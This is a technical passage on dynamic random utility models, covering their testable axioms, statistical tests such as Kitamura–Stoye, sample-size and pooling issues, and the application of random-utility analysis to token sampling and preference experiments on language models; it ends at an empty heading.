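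With four options, stability and the joint Block–Marschak inequalities don't guarantee that a panel fits DRUM, even if all menus are observed. Chambers and colleagues show this with an example based on one of the populations that choice shares from finite menus can't identify. When both periods have the same options, half of the people choose by the ranking w > x > y > z in both periods and half by x > w > z > y, except that everyone switches from y to z or from z to y if {y, z} is the menu in both periods. This panel satisfies both conditions but doesn't fit DRUM. Under DRUM, the other menu paths imply that someone who would choose y from {y, z} in period 1 would choose w from {w, x} in period 2. Everyone who would do that would also choose w from {w, x} in period 1, and everyone who would do that would choose y from {y, z} in period 2. She would therefore choose y in both periods, but nobody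 does.

Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, call such behaviour entangled and detect it with inequalities from physics. Give each person a score of 1 for choosing w or y and −1 for choosing x or z. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores of her choices from {w, x} and {y, z} in period 1, and let b₁ and b₂ be the corresponding scores in period 2. If the menu in one period doesn't affect her choice in the other, then

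a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂).

One of the brackets on the right is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. The population average must therefore lie between −2 and 2. In the example, the scores always match on three of the menu paths and never match on the fourth, so the average is 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4. If they matched 75% of the time on the three paths and 25% of the time on the fourth, the average would be exactly 2 and those four paths would fit DRUM. There are four inequalities of this kind, depending on which term has the minus sign. With two menus of two options in each period, these inequalities and stability are together enough to show that the choices could have been made separately.

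Stability and the joint inequalities guarantee that a panel fits DRUM if the choice shares in all but one period determine a unique distribution of rankings. Chambers and colleagues prove this for two periods. If the first-period shares come from only one distribution of rankings, an observer can work out what the people with each first ranking would choose in period 2. Stability and the joint inequalities ensure that these choices fit random utility, so each first ranking has its own distribution of second rankings. Combining these distributions gives the weights on profiles. Li reaches the same conclusion for any number of periods if every period except the last has three options. He claimed the result without this limit in an earlier draft, but has since corrected it. Kashaev and colleagues show that if the matrix leaves the weights undetermined in two or more periods, some panels satisfy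 stability and all the inequalities built from the static ones but don't fit DRUM.

### Adding virtual periods

We can find the missing restrictions by imagining that a period is repeated. If DRUM is true, each person has a ranking in period 2 and would use that same ranking to choose from different menus in several copies of the period. It must then be possible to extend the panel to these virtual periods without violating stability, so that period 1 and any one copy of period 2 together reproduce the original data.

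Two copies are enough to reveal the violation in the example with three options. Let one copy choose from {x, y} and the other from {x, z}. If the menu in period 1 was {x, y}, everyone ranks x in the middle, so exactly one copy chooses x. If the menu in period 1 was {x, z}, everyone ranks x first or last, so the copies either both choose x or both reject it. The joint choices of the two copies therefore depend on the menu in period 1, which violates stability in the extended panel. The violation does not appear in the original panel because no one made both choices.

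Kashaev and colleagues build a sequence of tests on this idea. With three options offered in pairs, removing redundant rows leaves 16 joint probabilities for two periods. Adding one virtual period gives 64 joint probabilities. These must satisfy the triangle conditions applied three times, and a fixed set of weighted averages must turn them back into the original 16. Each further virtual period can exclude more panels that are inconsistent with DRUM, and in the limit only consistent panels remain. The sequence may be infinite, so a panel that passes the first few tests could still fail a later one. Searching directly for non-negative weights on profiles avoids this problem if the matrix is small enough to handle.

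The August 2026 version of *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* proves that finitely many copies are enough to test a related condition, that people chose in one period without regard to the menu in the other. With one copy for each menu, the extended panel describes what a person would choose from every menu at once. The result doesn't assume that anyone has a ranking. A panel that fails the test can't fit DRUM, but a panel could pass even if people showed the attraction effect in every period, as long as the menu in one period didn't influence their choices in the other.

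## From axioms to statistical tests

The axioms restrict probabilities, but an observer sees only frequencies in a finite sample. Suppose stability of marginals holds, and the true share choosing x in period 2 is 60% after either of two period-1 menus. If 100 people face each period-1 menu, the two observed shares will be exactly equal in only about 6% of samples. An observer who treated every gap as a violation would therefore nearly always reject a true axiom.

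A statistical test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone produces when the axiom holds. In the earlier example of a violation, 60% of one group chose x and 80% of the other did. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six with 20 people in each group, and about one time in 500 with 100 in each.

### Which test fits which axiom

| Form | Axiom | What the observer compares | Fitting test |
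|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Contraction history independence | Later choices of people who took the same option from a shorter and a longer menu | Two-sided comparison of shares |
| Equality | Linear history independence | Second-stage choices at different probabilities of receiving the menu | Chi-squared test across groups |
| Equality | Separability (only the separate distributions of today's consumption and tomorrow's menu matter) | Demand for two tickets that differ only in how consumption and menu are correlated | Two-sided comparison of shares |
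| Equality | Stability of marginals | Choices in one period when the menus in other periods differ | Chi-squared test across groups |
| Zero share | Extremeness | How often people choose a mixture of other lotteries on the menu | Upper confidence limit |
| Inequality | Regularity | An option's share before and after an addition to the menu | One-sided comparison of shares |
| Inequality | Triangle condition | A sum of three pairwise shares | One-sided test of the sum |
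| Inequality | D-monotonicity and the joint Block–Marschak inequalities | Differences between the shares of many choice paths | Joint test of all the inequalities |
| Existence of weights | DRUM as a whole | Observed shares and the nearest mixture of preference profiles | Kitamura–Stoye test |
| Limit | Mixture continuity, finiteness and history continuity (behaviour after a history is a mixture of limits of behaviour after nearby histories without ties) | No finite comparison is enough | None without a further assumption, such as a cap on how fast shares can change |

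To test separability, an experimenter could offer half the subjects a ticket that gives either an apple today and menu A tomorrow, or a cake today and menu B tomorrow, with equal chances. The other half would get a ticket that pairs the apple with B and the cake with A. Both tickets give the same chances of each snack and each menu, so if preferences are separable, the same share of each group should prefer its ticket to a fixed alternative.

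When an axiom is an inequality, only a deviation in one direction counts against it. In the camera example, camera a's share rose from 40% to 50% when the shop added a third camera. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.08 with 100 buyers facing each menu and about 0.002 with 400. Even if nobody ever wanted the third camera, a's observed share would rise by chance in roughly half of all samples.

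Extremeness and Bayesian evolving utility (BEU) give some choices a probability of zero, such as taking a coin toss between two other tickets or, ties aside, giving up a free option. In theory, one such choice would refute the model. In an experiment, the subject may make it by accident, so the observer also needs to know how often subjects make mistakes such as choosing 10 tokens over 20. Even if nobody makes the forbidden choice in 300 trials, its true probability could be 1%, since a choice with that probability has a 5% chance of never appearing.

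Contraction history independence is hard to test directly because no sample can establish that the chosen option has exactly the same share in both menus. Comparing whole choice paths avoids this problem. Anyone who would buy x at the store with three brands of milk would also buy it at the store with two, so no path that begins with x can be more common at the three-brand store, whatever x's share there. At store A, which sells two brands, 8% of customers bought x and then y. If 80% of customers at store B, which sells three, bought x and 18% of those then switched to y, 14.4% of its customers bought x and then y, which is more than the 8% at store A and so violates the condition. With about 300 customers at each store, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a difference this large 80% of the time.

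### How many sequences a test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the share choosing x after a certain history depends on a menu that should be irrelevant. She assigns sequences of choices to two arms that differ only in that menu. If the true shares are 50% and 60%, the number of sequences she needs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, called the power of the test. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 sequences per arm.

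These 385 sequences must all contain the history in question. If only 5% of sequences do, the experimenter has to collect 7,700 per arm. The required sample grows quickly with the number of periods. Five choices between two options produce 32 possible histories, and even if all are equally common, she needs 12,320 sequences per arm to have 385 with each history.

If she then runs a separate test at the 5% level after each of the 32 histories, and the tests are independent, the probability of finding at least one violation by chance is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests to limit this risk. Each test then needs about 790 sequences per arm instead of 385, for a total of about 25,000 per arm. If one of the histories occurs in only 1% of sequences, testing it with the same power takes about 79,000 sequences per arm.

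Rare histories therefore increase the amount of data needed much more than the number of tests does. An experimenter can reduce both effects by choosing a few common histories in advance. Single-period conditions can also involve many comparisons. Three options have only two distinct triangle inequalities, because different labellings repeat the same ones, but ten options have 240. Testing each inequality separately and correcting for the number of tests can miss a violation that shows up weakly in many of them, so it is often better to test all the restrictions together.

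### The Kitamura–Stoye test

Kitamura and Stoye developed a joint test in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) that economists now use for both random utility and DRUM. It measures how far the observed shares lie from the cone of all non-negative combinations of the choice patterns that rational types would produce. Each type is a ranking or, for a panel, a preference profile.

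Write ρ̂ for the observed shares, A for the matrix whose columns are the types' choices, and N for the sample size. The test statistic is

J = N × the smallest value of ‖ρ̂ − Aν‖² over all ν ≥ 0,

where the double bars denote ordinary distance, so J is zero if some mixture of types reproduces the shares exactly. Otherwise, the observer needs to know how large J could become by chance if the true shares fitted the model.

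But this depends on where the true shares lie. If they are well inside the cone, small errors leave the sample inside too, and J is almost always zero. If they lie on an edge, J is often positive. If they lie where several edges meet, chance can break several inequalities at once.

Suppose the model has two inequalities, and both hold with equality in the population. The observer's estimates of the two are independent, each with a standard error of 1, and J is the sum of the squared shortfalls. In her sample, one inequality fails by 1.8 and the other holds by 1.5, so J is 1.8², or 3.24. If she assumes that the second inequality also holds with room to spare in the population, she'll compare J with the critical value for one inequality, 2.71, and reject the model. But both inequalities could have failed by chance, so the correct critical value is the one for two, 4.23.

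Kitamura and Stoye's solution is to tighten the constraints slightly before calculating the critical value. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) gives the formulas. With H types, each weight in ν must now be at least τ/H, where

τ = √(log N / N).

Among these tightened mixtures, the observer finds η̂, the one closest to her data. She then resamples N people from her data with replacement and calculates their shares ρ̂*. The difference ρ̂* − ρ̂ approximates sampling error. She adds it to η̂ to simulate data from a population that satisfies the model, and measures the distance of the simulated data from the tightened cone as before. Repeating the steps from the resampling onward many times, say 999, gives a distribution of distances that chance could produce. The 95th percentile is the critical value at the 5% level, and the p-value is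 the fraction of these distances at least as large as J.

When three options are offered in pairs, the left-hand side of the triangle condition is the total weight of three of the six rankings. The tightening requires each ranking to have a weight of at least τ/6, so the left-hand side must be at least τ/2. With 350 people per pair, τ/2 is about 6.5 percentage points. If the sample satisfies the condition by less than this margin, the procedure treats it as one that chance could easily have broken. If the sample satisfies it by much more, the condition has little effect on the critical value. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error, so a condition that holds with equality in the population will eventually fall within the margin.

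Earlier tests of inequalities used similar corrections but needed a full list of the inequalities, which nobody can compute from the types for large problems. Kitamura and Stoye put the minimum on the types' weights instead, which tightens the inequalities without listing them. They prove that the rate of false rejections in large samples stays at or below the chosen level throughout a broad class of populations, including those near an edge of the cone. They applied the test to UK household spending on up to five goods. The estimated shares lay outside the cone, but not by a statistically significant distance.

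### Faster computation

Finding J takes one search for the best weights, and finding the critical value takes hundreds or thousands more. The simplest method lists every ranking, which soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, calculate that the list for 13 options with only pairwise choices would take up about 61 gigabytes.

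Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021) use column generation to avoid listing every ranking. Their algorithm starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture of them closest to the data. It then adds the ranking that would most improve the fit and repeats the process. When no ranking would improve the fit, the current mixture is the closest possible. Searching for a new ranking is the slow step. Heuristics can often find a useful one quickly, but an exact search is needed to show that none is left.

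Chang and colleagues turn this search into a shortest-path problem. They use a network with a node for every subset of the options, where each step adds one option. A route from the empty set to the full set adds all the options in some order, from worst to best, and so represents a ranking. The better the choices implied by a step would correct the current errors, the shorter that step's length, and the shortest route gives the ranking to add. For 25 options, the network has about 420 million steps, whereas there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings. They run the search on a graphics processor, which can evaluate many steps at once.

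They tested the method on a pilot data set about choice overload, with 24 options, a default and 301 menus. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the best existing method took 57 hours and theirs took 25 minutes. For data with many large menus, a second algorithm works directly with the Block–Marschak inequalities and treats the shares for unobserved menus as unknowns. Memory is the main limitation, because the network doubles in size with each new option. With 32 gigabytes of memory, the shortest-path method could handle up to 35 options.

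They also replaced the tightening step with the numerical delta method of Hong and Li (2018). This method moves the observed shares slightly in the direction of each bootstrap error, measures the change in their distance from the set of consistent shares, and scales that change up. Every step then solves the same kind of problem. Most bootstrap calculations can stop early, once it is clear which side of the threshold the result will fall on. Any that remain unclear count in favour of random utility, so imprecise computation can't cause a false rejection.

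The p-value for the pilot data was 0.139, so the test did not reject random utility. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random subsets of 12 options plus the default, using only menus of two or three. The median p-value was 0.42, compared with 0.14 when they used all the options with the same menu sizes. Having more options gives more menus to compare, which seems to have strengthened the evidence against random utility in these data.

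The shortest-path method applies to choices in one period. A panel is harder because the value of adding a preference profile depends on its choices in several periods jointly, so one can't search for the best ranking in each period separately. A faster method is unnecessary for small panels, since three options over three periods give only 216 profiles.

### Lottery choices by 2,135 people

Kashaev and colleagues applied the Kitamura–Stoye test to a panel of this size from the Mechanical Turk experiment. One lottery gave equal chances of 0 and 50 tokens, and another gave equal chances of 10 and 30. The third mixed the two equally, giving a 25% chance of each prize. Participants had already seen these lotteries in an earlier task and were paid for one randomly selected choice. Each participant saw the three possible pairs of lotteries in one of six random orders, so about 356 people followed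 each menu path.

Someone who tosses a coin for each choice has a 25% chance of choosing in a cycle. About 8% of participants did so, so at most about 32% could have been tossing coins, apart from sampling error. That share would be lower if anyone else chose in a cycle. The test did not reject DRUM (p = 0.72) but rejected its expected-utility version (p < 0.001).

The expected-utility version is much more restrictive. The third lottery is a mixture of the other two, so its expected utility must lie between theirs. This allows only two of the six rankings, which reduces the number of profiles from 216 to eight. In any period, the share choosing the first lottery over the second must equal both the share choosing the first over the mixture and the share choosing the mixture over the second. General DRUM does not require these shares to be equal.

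The rejection doesn't show that participants' underlying tastes violated expected utility. Logit mistakes would also break the equalities, because they bring choices involving the mixture closer to an even split. An actual preference for or against mixtures could break the equalities too, and the p-value doesn't show which explanation is right.

Kashaev and colleagues checked whether the DRUM test could have detected a violation by simulating three populations making the same kinds of choice and running the test 1,000 times for each sample size.

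| Share choosing x over y, y over z, x over z | Left-hand side of the triangle condition | Rejections with 10 people per path | With 175 | With 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 80% | −0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20%, 20%, 50% | −0.1 | 25.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0 | 13.6% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

The last population only just satisfies the triangle condition, so every rejection for it is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is well above the nominal 5% with 10 people per path, but close to 5% at the size of the real experiment. At that size, the test also detected both violations every time.

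However, both simulated violations break the static triangle condition in every period, and choices are independent across periods. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about power against panels in which each period passes on its own and only the joint shares violate DRUM. In a separate simulation with household budgets, the test rejected such a panel every time, even with 50 people per choice path, but that panel was easy to detect because it also violated stability by 17 percentage points.

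The design also limits what the experiment could test. Each participant saw every pair exactly once, so the data cover only six of the 27 possible menu paths, and no two of these six differ in just one period. The observer can check whether the order of earlier pairs affects the share choosing x in the last period, but she can't test the full stability condition, which requires that changing the menu in one period leave joint behaviour in the other two unchanged.

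Even when a powerful test doesn't reject DRUM, many different processes could have produced the choices. A population of coin-tossers would pass, because their choices match those of people whose ranking is drawn with equal probabilities in each period. A population of people with fixed rankings would also pass. A p-value of 0.72 doesn't mean that DRUM has a 72% probability of being true, and it isn't evidence for any particular process of tastes within DRUM.

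### Errors from pooling

Combining several periods into one cross-section can lead researchers to reject a true model, because it ignores changes in tastes. Averaging over menu paths within a single period can also hide a real violation. We can restate an example from Kashaev and colleagues using the shoppers who buy milk and bread. Among those who will face one set of prices in period 2, half buy the milk-heavy bundle in period 1, whether milk is cheap or expensive in that period. Among those who will face the other set, two thirds do. Later prices should not affect earlier purchases, so this difference violates stability. But if the two groups are the same size, the average share buying the milk-heavy bundle in period 1 is 58% at both milk prices, which fits random utility.

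When the groups differ in size, the same behaviour can produce a rejection. Suppose almost everyone who faces cheap milk in period 1 is in the group where half buy the milk-heavy bundle, and almost everyone who faces expensive milk is in the group where two thirds do. The combined shares are then close to 50% when milk is cheap and 67% when it is expensive. Whether the cross-section passes depends on how many people happened to follow each path. Keeping the paths separate avoids both mistakes.

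Pooling can also make a sample look larger than it is. If 100 people make ten choices each, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 choices estimate the overall share only as precisely as about 270 independent choices would. The bootstrap should therefore resample people, keeping each person's choices together. This works if different people choose independently, even if each person's own choices are strongly correlated.

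### Whether one person's repeated choices are independent

An observer testing a single person can't draw a new sample of people, so she needs an assumption about how that person's choices relate to each other. The psychologists Michel Regenwetter and Michael Birnbaum have disagreed in a series of papers about what to assume.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) asked 18 people to choose between pairs of gambles. Each set of five gambles made ten pairs, and each person saw every pair 20 times, with other choices in between. The researchers treated the 20 answers to a pair as independent draws from a fixed distribution. For nearly everyone, the resulting choice proportions fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

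Birnbaum (2011) objected that such shares can hide intransitive preferences. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x on half of the days, and makes the three opposite choices on the other days. Her choices are intransitive every day, but she chooses each option in a pair half of the time, so her shares satisfy the triangle condition. An observer can detect the cycles only by looking at the three choices she made on the same day.

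Dependence between choices also affects the margin of error. If someone has a 50% chance of choosing x on each of 20 independent trials, the standard error of her observed share is about 11 percentage points. If she instead keeps each preference for four trials before drawing a new one, it is about 22 points. An observer who wrongly assumed independence would then find violations too often.

Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has a true pattern of preferences during each block of trials but sometimes makes errors in expressing it. The pattern may change from block to block. Researchers can estimate the error rate by showing each pair of options twice within a block, since a person whose preference hasn't changed gives two different answers only by mistake.

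Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo (2011) replied that counting whole patterns needs similar assumptions. The observer still has to assume that the patterns in different blocks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the true preference didn't change within a block. If she divides the trials in the wrong places, intransitive preferences can look transitive. There are also far more patterns to estimate, since ten pairs give only ten shares but 1,024 possible patterns, of which 120 are transitive. Twenty repetitions are too few to estimate how common each pattern is.

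Birnbaum (2012) then tested independence directly in *A Statistical Test of Independence in Choice Data with Repeated Measures*. He counted how many answers differed between each pair of trial blocks. If every answer is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, distant blocks should differ no more than neighbouring ones. He compared the counts with those from randomly rearranged data and concluded that independence failed in Regenwetter's experiment. Cha, Choi, Guo, Regenwetter and Zwilling (2013) replied that the tests had unknown false-alarm rates. They also reported that participants who failed the tests with one set of gambles didn't reliably fail with another.

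Birnbaum is right that pairwise shares can't rule out intransitive patterns, as the example of the two opposite cycles shows. But a failure of independence is not in itself evidence against random utility. DRUM allows a person's utilities to persist from one choice to the next, which would make her answers similar in neighbouring blocks. This dependence would invalidate the usual standard errors.

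The dispute mostly does not affect Kashaev and colleagues' experiment, because each participant contributes one sequence of three choices and the test compares groups of different people. The sequences can be independent even if the choices within each one are not.

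## How sampling noise in a language model meets the single-choice conditions

People remember their earlier answers, so an observer can't easily tell whether one person's repeated choices are independent. This is much less of a problem with a language model, because an experimenter can ask it the same question in many separate calls, with nothing carried over between them. The answers then differ mainly because each is drawn at random using a known formula.

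### From scores to a sampled answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler then draws one token from the whole vocabulary by the logit rule, with the temperature as the noise scale. If the prompt lists two options and asks for only "A" or "B", the first token of the answer is a choice. When A's score is one point higher than B's, 73% of the valid answers are A at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

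Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that token sampling is exactly a random utility model, with the model's token scores as utilities and a Gumbel shock for each token. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

A logit fit to a single prompt gives no evidence about preferences, because any positive probabilities over one menu fit the logit rule if each option's score is the logarithm of its probability. A test of preferences has to check whether the scores stay the same when the menu, the order or the wording changes. Adding an option lengthens the prompt, so the model recalculates all its scores. It could choose camera a 40% of the time from two cameras and 50% of the time from three, which would show the attraction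 effect even though the model follows the logit rule exactly in both prompts.

An experimenter could instead remove an option by leaving the prompt alone and preventing the sampler from using that option's label. The other options' scores would not change, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would hold automatically. Testing the model's preferences therefore requires changing the prompt.

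### What the noise breaks when scores are fixed

Suppose a model's scores are as stable as possible, so that each lottery's score is its expected utility regardless of what else is on the menu or how the prompt presents it. Suppose also that the temperature is 1. The results below follow from these assumptions and are not findings about any actual model.

The model violates linearity and extremeness, as does any logit agent whose scores are expected utilities. If lottery p scores two points more than q, the model chooses p 88.1% of the time. Mixing each lottery half and half with the same third lottery halves the gap and lowers that share to 73.1%. A test with about 105 answers per menu would detect this difference 80% of the time.

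Halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the temperature, so lowering the temperature may help find the cause of a violation. If sampling noise is the only cause, asking about the mixed menu at a temperature of 0.5 brings the share back to 88.1%. The share will generally differ from 88.1% if the scores themselves don't follow expected utility.

If two lotteries score 0 and 2, the model chooses a coin toss between them 24.5% of the time when all three are on the menu. Extremeness requires this probability to be zero. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces it to 0.7%, but no positive temperature makes it zero.

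Near copies cause the same problem as the red and blue buses, and a lower temperature may not reduce it. Suppose an experimenter takes two tickets with the same score and replaces the second with two near copies of it, each mixed with a tiny chance of some other prize. The first ticket's share falls from 50% to about 33.3% and does not return to 50% as the copies become more like the original. With equal scores, this happens at every positive temperature.

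Frick and colleagues count a menu as free of ties only if small changes of this kind have almost no effect on choice shares. Under the logit rule, every option has a positive share, and splitting an option with share r into two near copies divides the share of every other option by 1 + r. So no menu with two or more options is free of ties in their sense, even when the scores are far apart.

This affects two further axioms that Frick and colleagues use for sequences of choices. History continuity requires behaviour after a history to be a mixture of limits of behaviour after nearby histories without ties. If a history includes a choice between two options, every sufficiently close history includes a choice between at least two, so none of them is free of ties. The condition therefore fails even if the model's later choices don't depend on the past. Separability, the condition that only the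 separate distributions of today's consumption and tomorrow's menu matter, applies only to menus free of ties, which here are the menus with a single option. The model always chooses that option, so any model of this kind satisfies the axiom, including one whose choices depend strongly on how today's consumption and tomorrow's menu are correlated. An experimenter can learn about separability by directly comparing demand for two tickets that differ only in this correlation, without requiring menus free of ties.

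The noise also applies to each answer as a whole, as the shocks in dynamic logit apply to actions, so a model choosing between menus would sometimes pick a smaller menu over one that has all the same options and more.

The same noise meets the single-choice conditions when the model chooses from a fixed list of options with certain outcomes, because fixed scores with Gumbel shocks satisfy regularity, the triangle condition, all the Block–Marschak inequalities and IIA. If the model answers in a separate call each period, its choices also satisfy the dynamic random utility model (DRUM). Choices among lotteries pass too if the test treats the lotteries as items on a list. In Kashaev and colleagues' Mechanical Turk experiment, the human participants' choices fit DRUM but not its expected-utility version. Such a model's choices would also fit DRUM, and would fail the expected-utility version given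 a large enough sample.

A model can satisfy linearity under softmax sampling. For example, a model that imitated a population of expected-utility maximisers could score each option by the logarithm of the share of the population that would choose it. Its choices at a temperature of 1 would then satisfy linearity, but its scores would depend on the menu and would not be expected utilities.

Many applications also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. This can break regularity even when the scores are fixed. Suppose the threshold is 90% and x, y and z have odds of 91 to 9 to 8. When the menu is {x, y}, x alone has 91%, so the sampler drops y. Adding z reduces x to 84%, so the sampler keeps y as well, and y's share rises from zero to 9%. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by setting the threshold to 100%.

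### Portfolio choices by twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested how stable the scores of real models are by giving twelve models choices between investment portfolios. In each prompt, they gave every portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies, and asked for the label of the preferred portfolio. The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

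Seven of the models were open-weight, so the researchers read the scores directly. For the other five, hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the shares from repeated answers. In the main experiment, all twelve models answered with a single token at a temperature of 1, without reasoning first. Most menus appeared in both orders, so the researchers could subtract any bonus a model gave an option for its position.

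| Diagnostic | Menus | What the score measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All pairs | Probability of a valid label | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio under both labels | 1 minus the difference between the labels' shares | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | How often the better portfolio is the likelier answer | 1.00 for all |
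| Transitivity | Three portfolios in pairs | If x beats y and y beats z, how often x beats z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Portfolios between a better and a worse one, each against a fixed alternative | How often the preference switches along the way | 1.00 for all |
| IIA | A pair, then the same pair plus a portfolio worse than both | 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the pair's odds change | 0.12 to 0.92 |

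The models were therefore good at recognising a better portfolio and ranked portfolios fairly consistently. But the transitivity score doesn't show whether their choices fit random utility, because it uses only the more likely answer in each pair, whereas the triangle condition uses the share of times each answer is given. If x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time and x beats z 60% of the time, the choices are transitive but violate the triangle condition. If the shares are 60%, 60% and 40%, the choices are not transitive in this sense but still fit random utility.

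The IIA scores are much lower. Google's Gemma 4 has the lowest average, 0.12, which corresponds to the third portfolio changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the highest, 0.92, which corresponds to a change of about 17%. These conversions are rough because each score is an average over many menus. The hosted models' scores also include sampling error. With 50 answers per menu and choice shares near one half, a model that satisfied IIA perfectly would score only about 0.85 if each menu appeared in one order.

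A failure of IIA is compatible with random utility, but a failure of regularity isn't. Buchanan and Foster report no regularity test, though their design gives some idea of what one would find. Suppose x has a share of s in the original pair, and adding a third portfolio multiplies its odds against y by k, where k is greater than 1. The share of x then rises, which violates regularity, unless the third portfolio takes a share of at least

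(1 − s)(1 − 1/k).

If x starts at 50%, the third portfolio would have to take about 47% of choices for regularity to hold when k is 15, and about 7% when k is 1.17. In pairs where one portfolio was clearly worse, the open-weight models had an average score gap of 6.1, which means odds of roughly 450 to 1 against the worse portfolio. A third portfolio that is worse than both others is therefore unlikely to take 47%. Some of the IIA failures probably also break regularity, at least in models with large score gaps. But a model with a strong position bias might often choose the third portfolio when it appears in the favoured position. Settling the question would require averaging each portfolio's share over all orders and comparing the averages between menus.

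The IIA score also makes models with small score gaps look more consistent. Buchanan and Foster estimate that each extra percentage point of expected return raises an option's score by 1.48 in Gemma 4 but by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. Measured in expected return, the typical shift is then roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4 percentage points for Llama, which reverses their order. For the same reason, doubling the temperature would raise Gemma 4's IIA score from 0.12 to about 0.4 without making its preferences any more stable.

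### The effects of position and wording

When both labels described the same portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B split its answers about 58 to 42 between the two positions, while Qwen 3 14B chose the same position almost every time. This bias also affects choices between different portfolios, which contradicts Buchanan and Foster's argument that it has no economic consequence because it matters only when the portfolios are identical. In their appendix, they counted how often the seven open-weight models' likelier answer stayed in the same position when the portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons between a higher return and a lower risk, and in 42% of those between portfolios that were about equally good according to the fitted utility.

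Position therefore matters most when the model is close to indifferent, as a logit rule with a position bonus predicts. A one-point bonus reverses a half-point preference but not a six-point preference.

Changing the wording can affect the fitted preferences too. The researchers summarised each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β is risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β. They then repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other prompts, one a compact list and the other a neutral rewording. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the neutral one and 0.00015 with the compact list.

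For example, one portfolio has a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 12% return with a standard deviation of 40%. According to the fitted utilities, Llama would choose the safer portfolio 57% of the time under the original wording but only 47% of the time with the compact list. Both prompts offer the same two portfolios, so no fixed set of scores for them can produce both shares at the same temperature.

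Training can make the scores more stable. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its score gaps matched a chosen utility function. For a nearly risk-neutral utility, training only to match the gaps gave an IIA score of 0.36. Also penalising the model for responding to position or to inferior third portfolios raised the IIA score to 0.95. For a more risk-averse utility, the same change raised it from 0.59 to 0.80. The sampling rule was the same throughout, so the instability comes from the scores the model has learnt to calculate.

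### Utilities fitted to pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which state in a pair they preferred. Since 500 states make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the comparisons likely to be most informative.

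They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model with normal shocks. The utility of each outcome x has an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the shocks to different outcomes are independent. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If this formula fits all the pairwise shares exactly, they satisfy the triangle condition, because they come from a random utility model. A poor fit wouldn't refute random utility, since the shocks might not be normal or independent.

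Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles. When they sampled three outcomes at a time, the probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. This is good evidence that these models' answers were not arbitrary. However, pairwise choices can't test regularity or IIA, and the largest menu effects in the portfolio experiment occurred when a third option appeared.

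The fitted variances also combine several kinds of noise. To deal with order effects, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and added up the answers, whereas Buchanan and Foster corrected the scores. The two methods can give different results. Suppose x scores one point more than y, and being listed first adds two points. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. Adding up the answers gives x a share of 61%, but correcting the scores gives 73%. Adding up the answers would also make a model that always answered "A" appear exactly indifferent between all outcomes.

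Without a position bonus, changing the temperature would mostly rescale the fitted utilities and leave their ranking unchanged. With the bonus in this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces x's combined share from 61% to 56%, because the model's choices follow position more consistently. Close to zero, the share is 50%. A lower temperature can therefore make a model's preference look weaker even though its scores haven't changed. An experimenter checking whether fitted utilities are robust to temperature should report the shares for each presentation order separately.

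### What a temperature of zero can show

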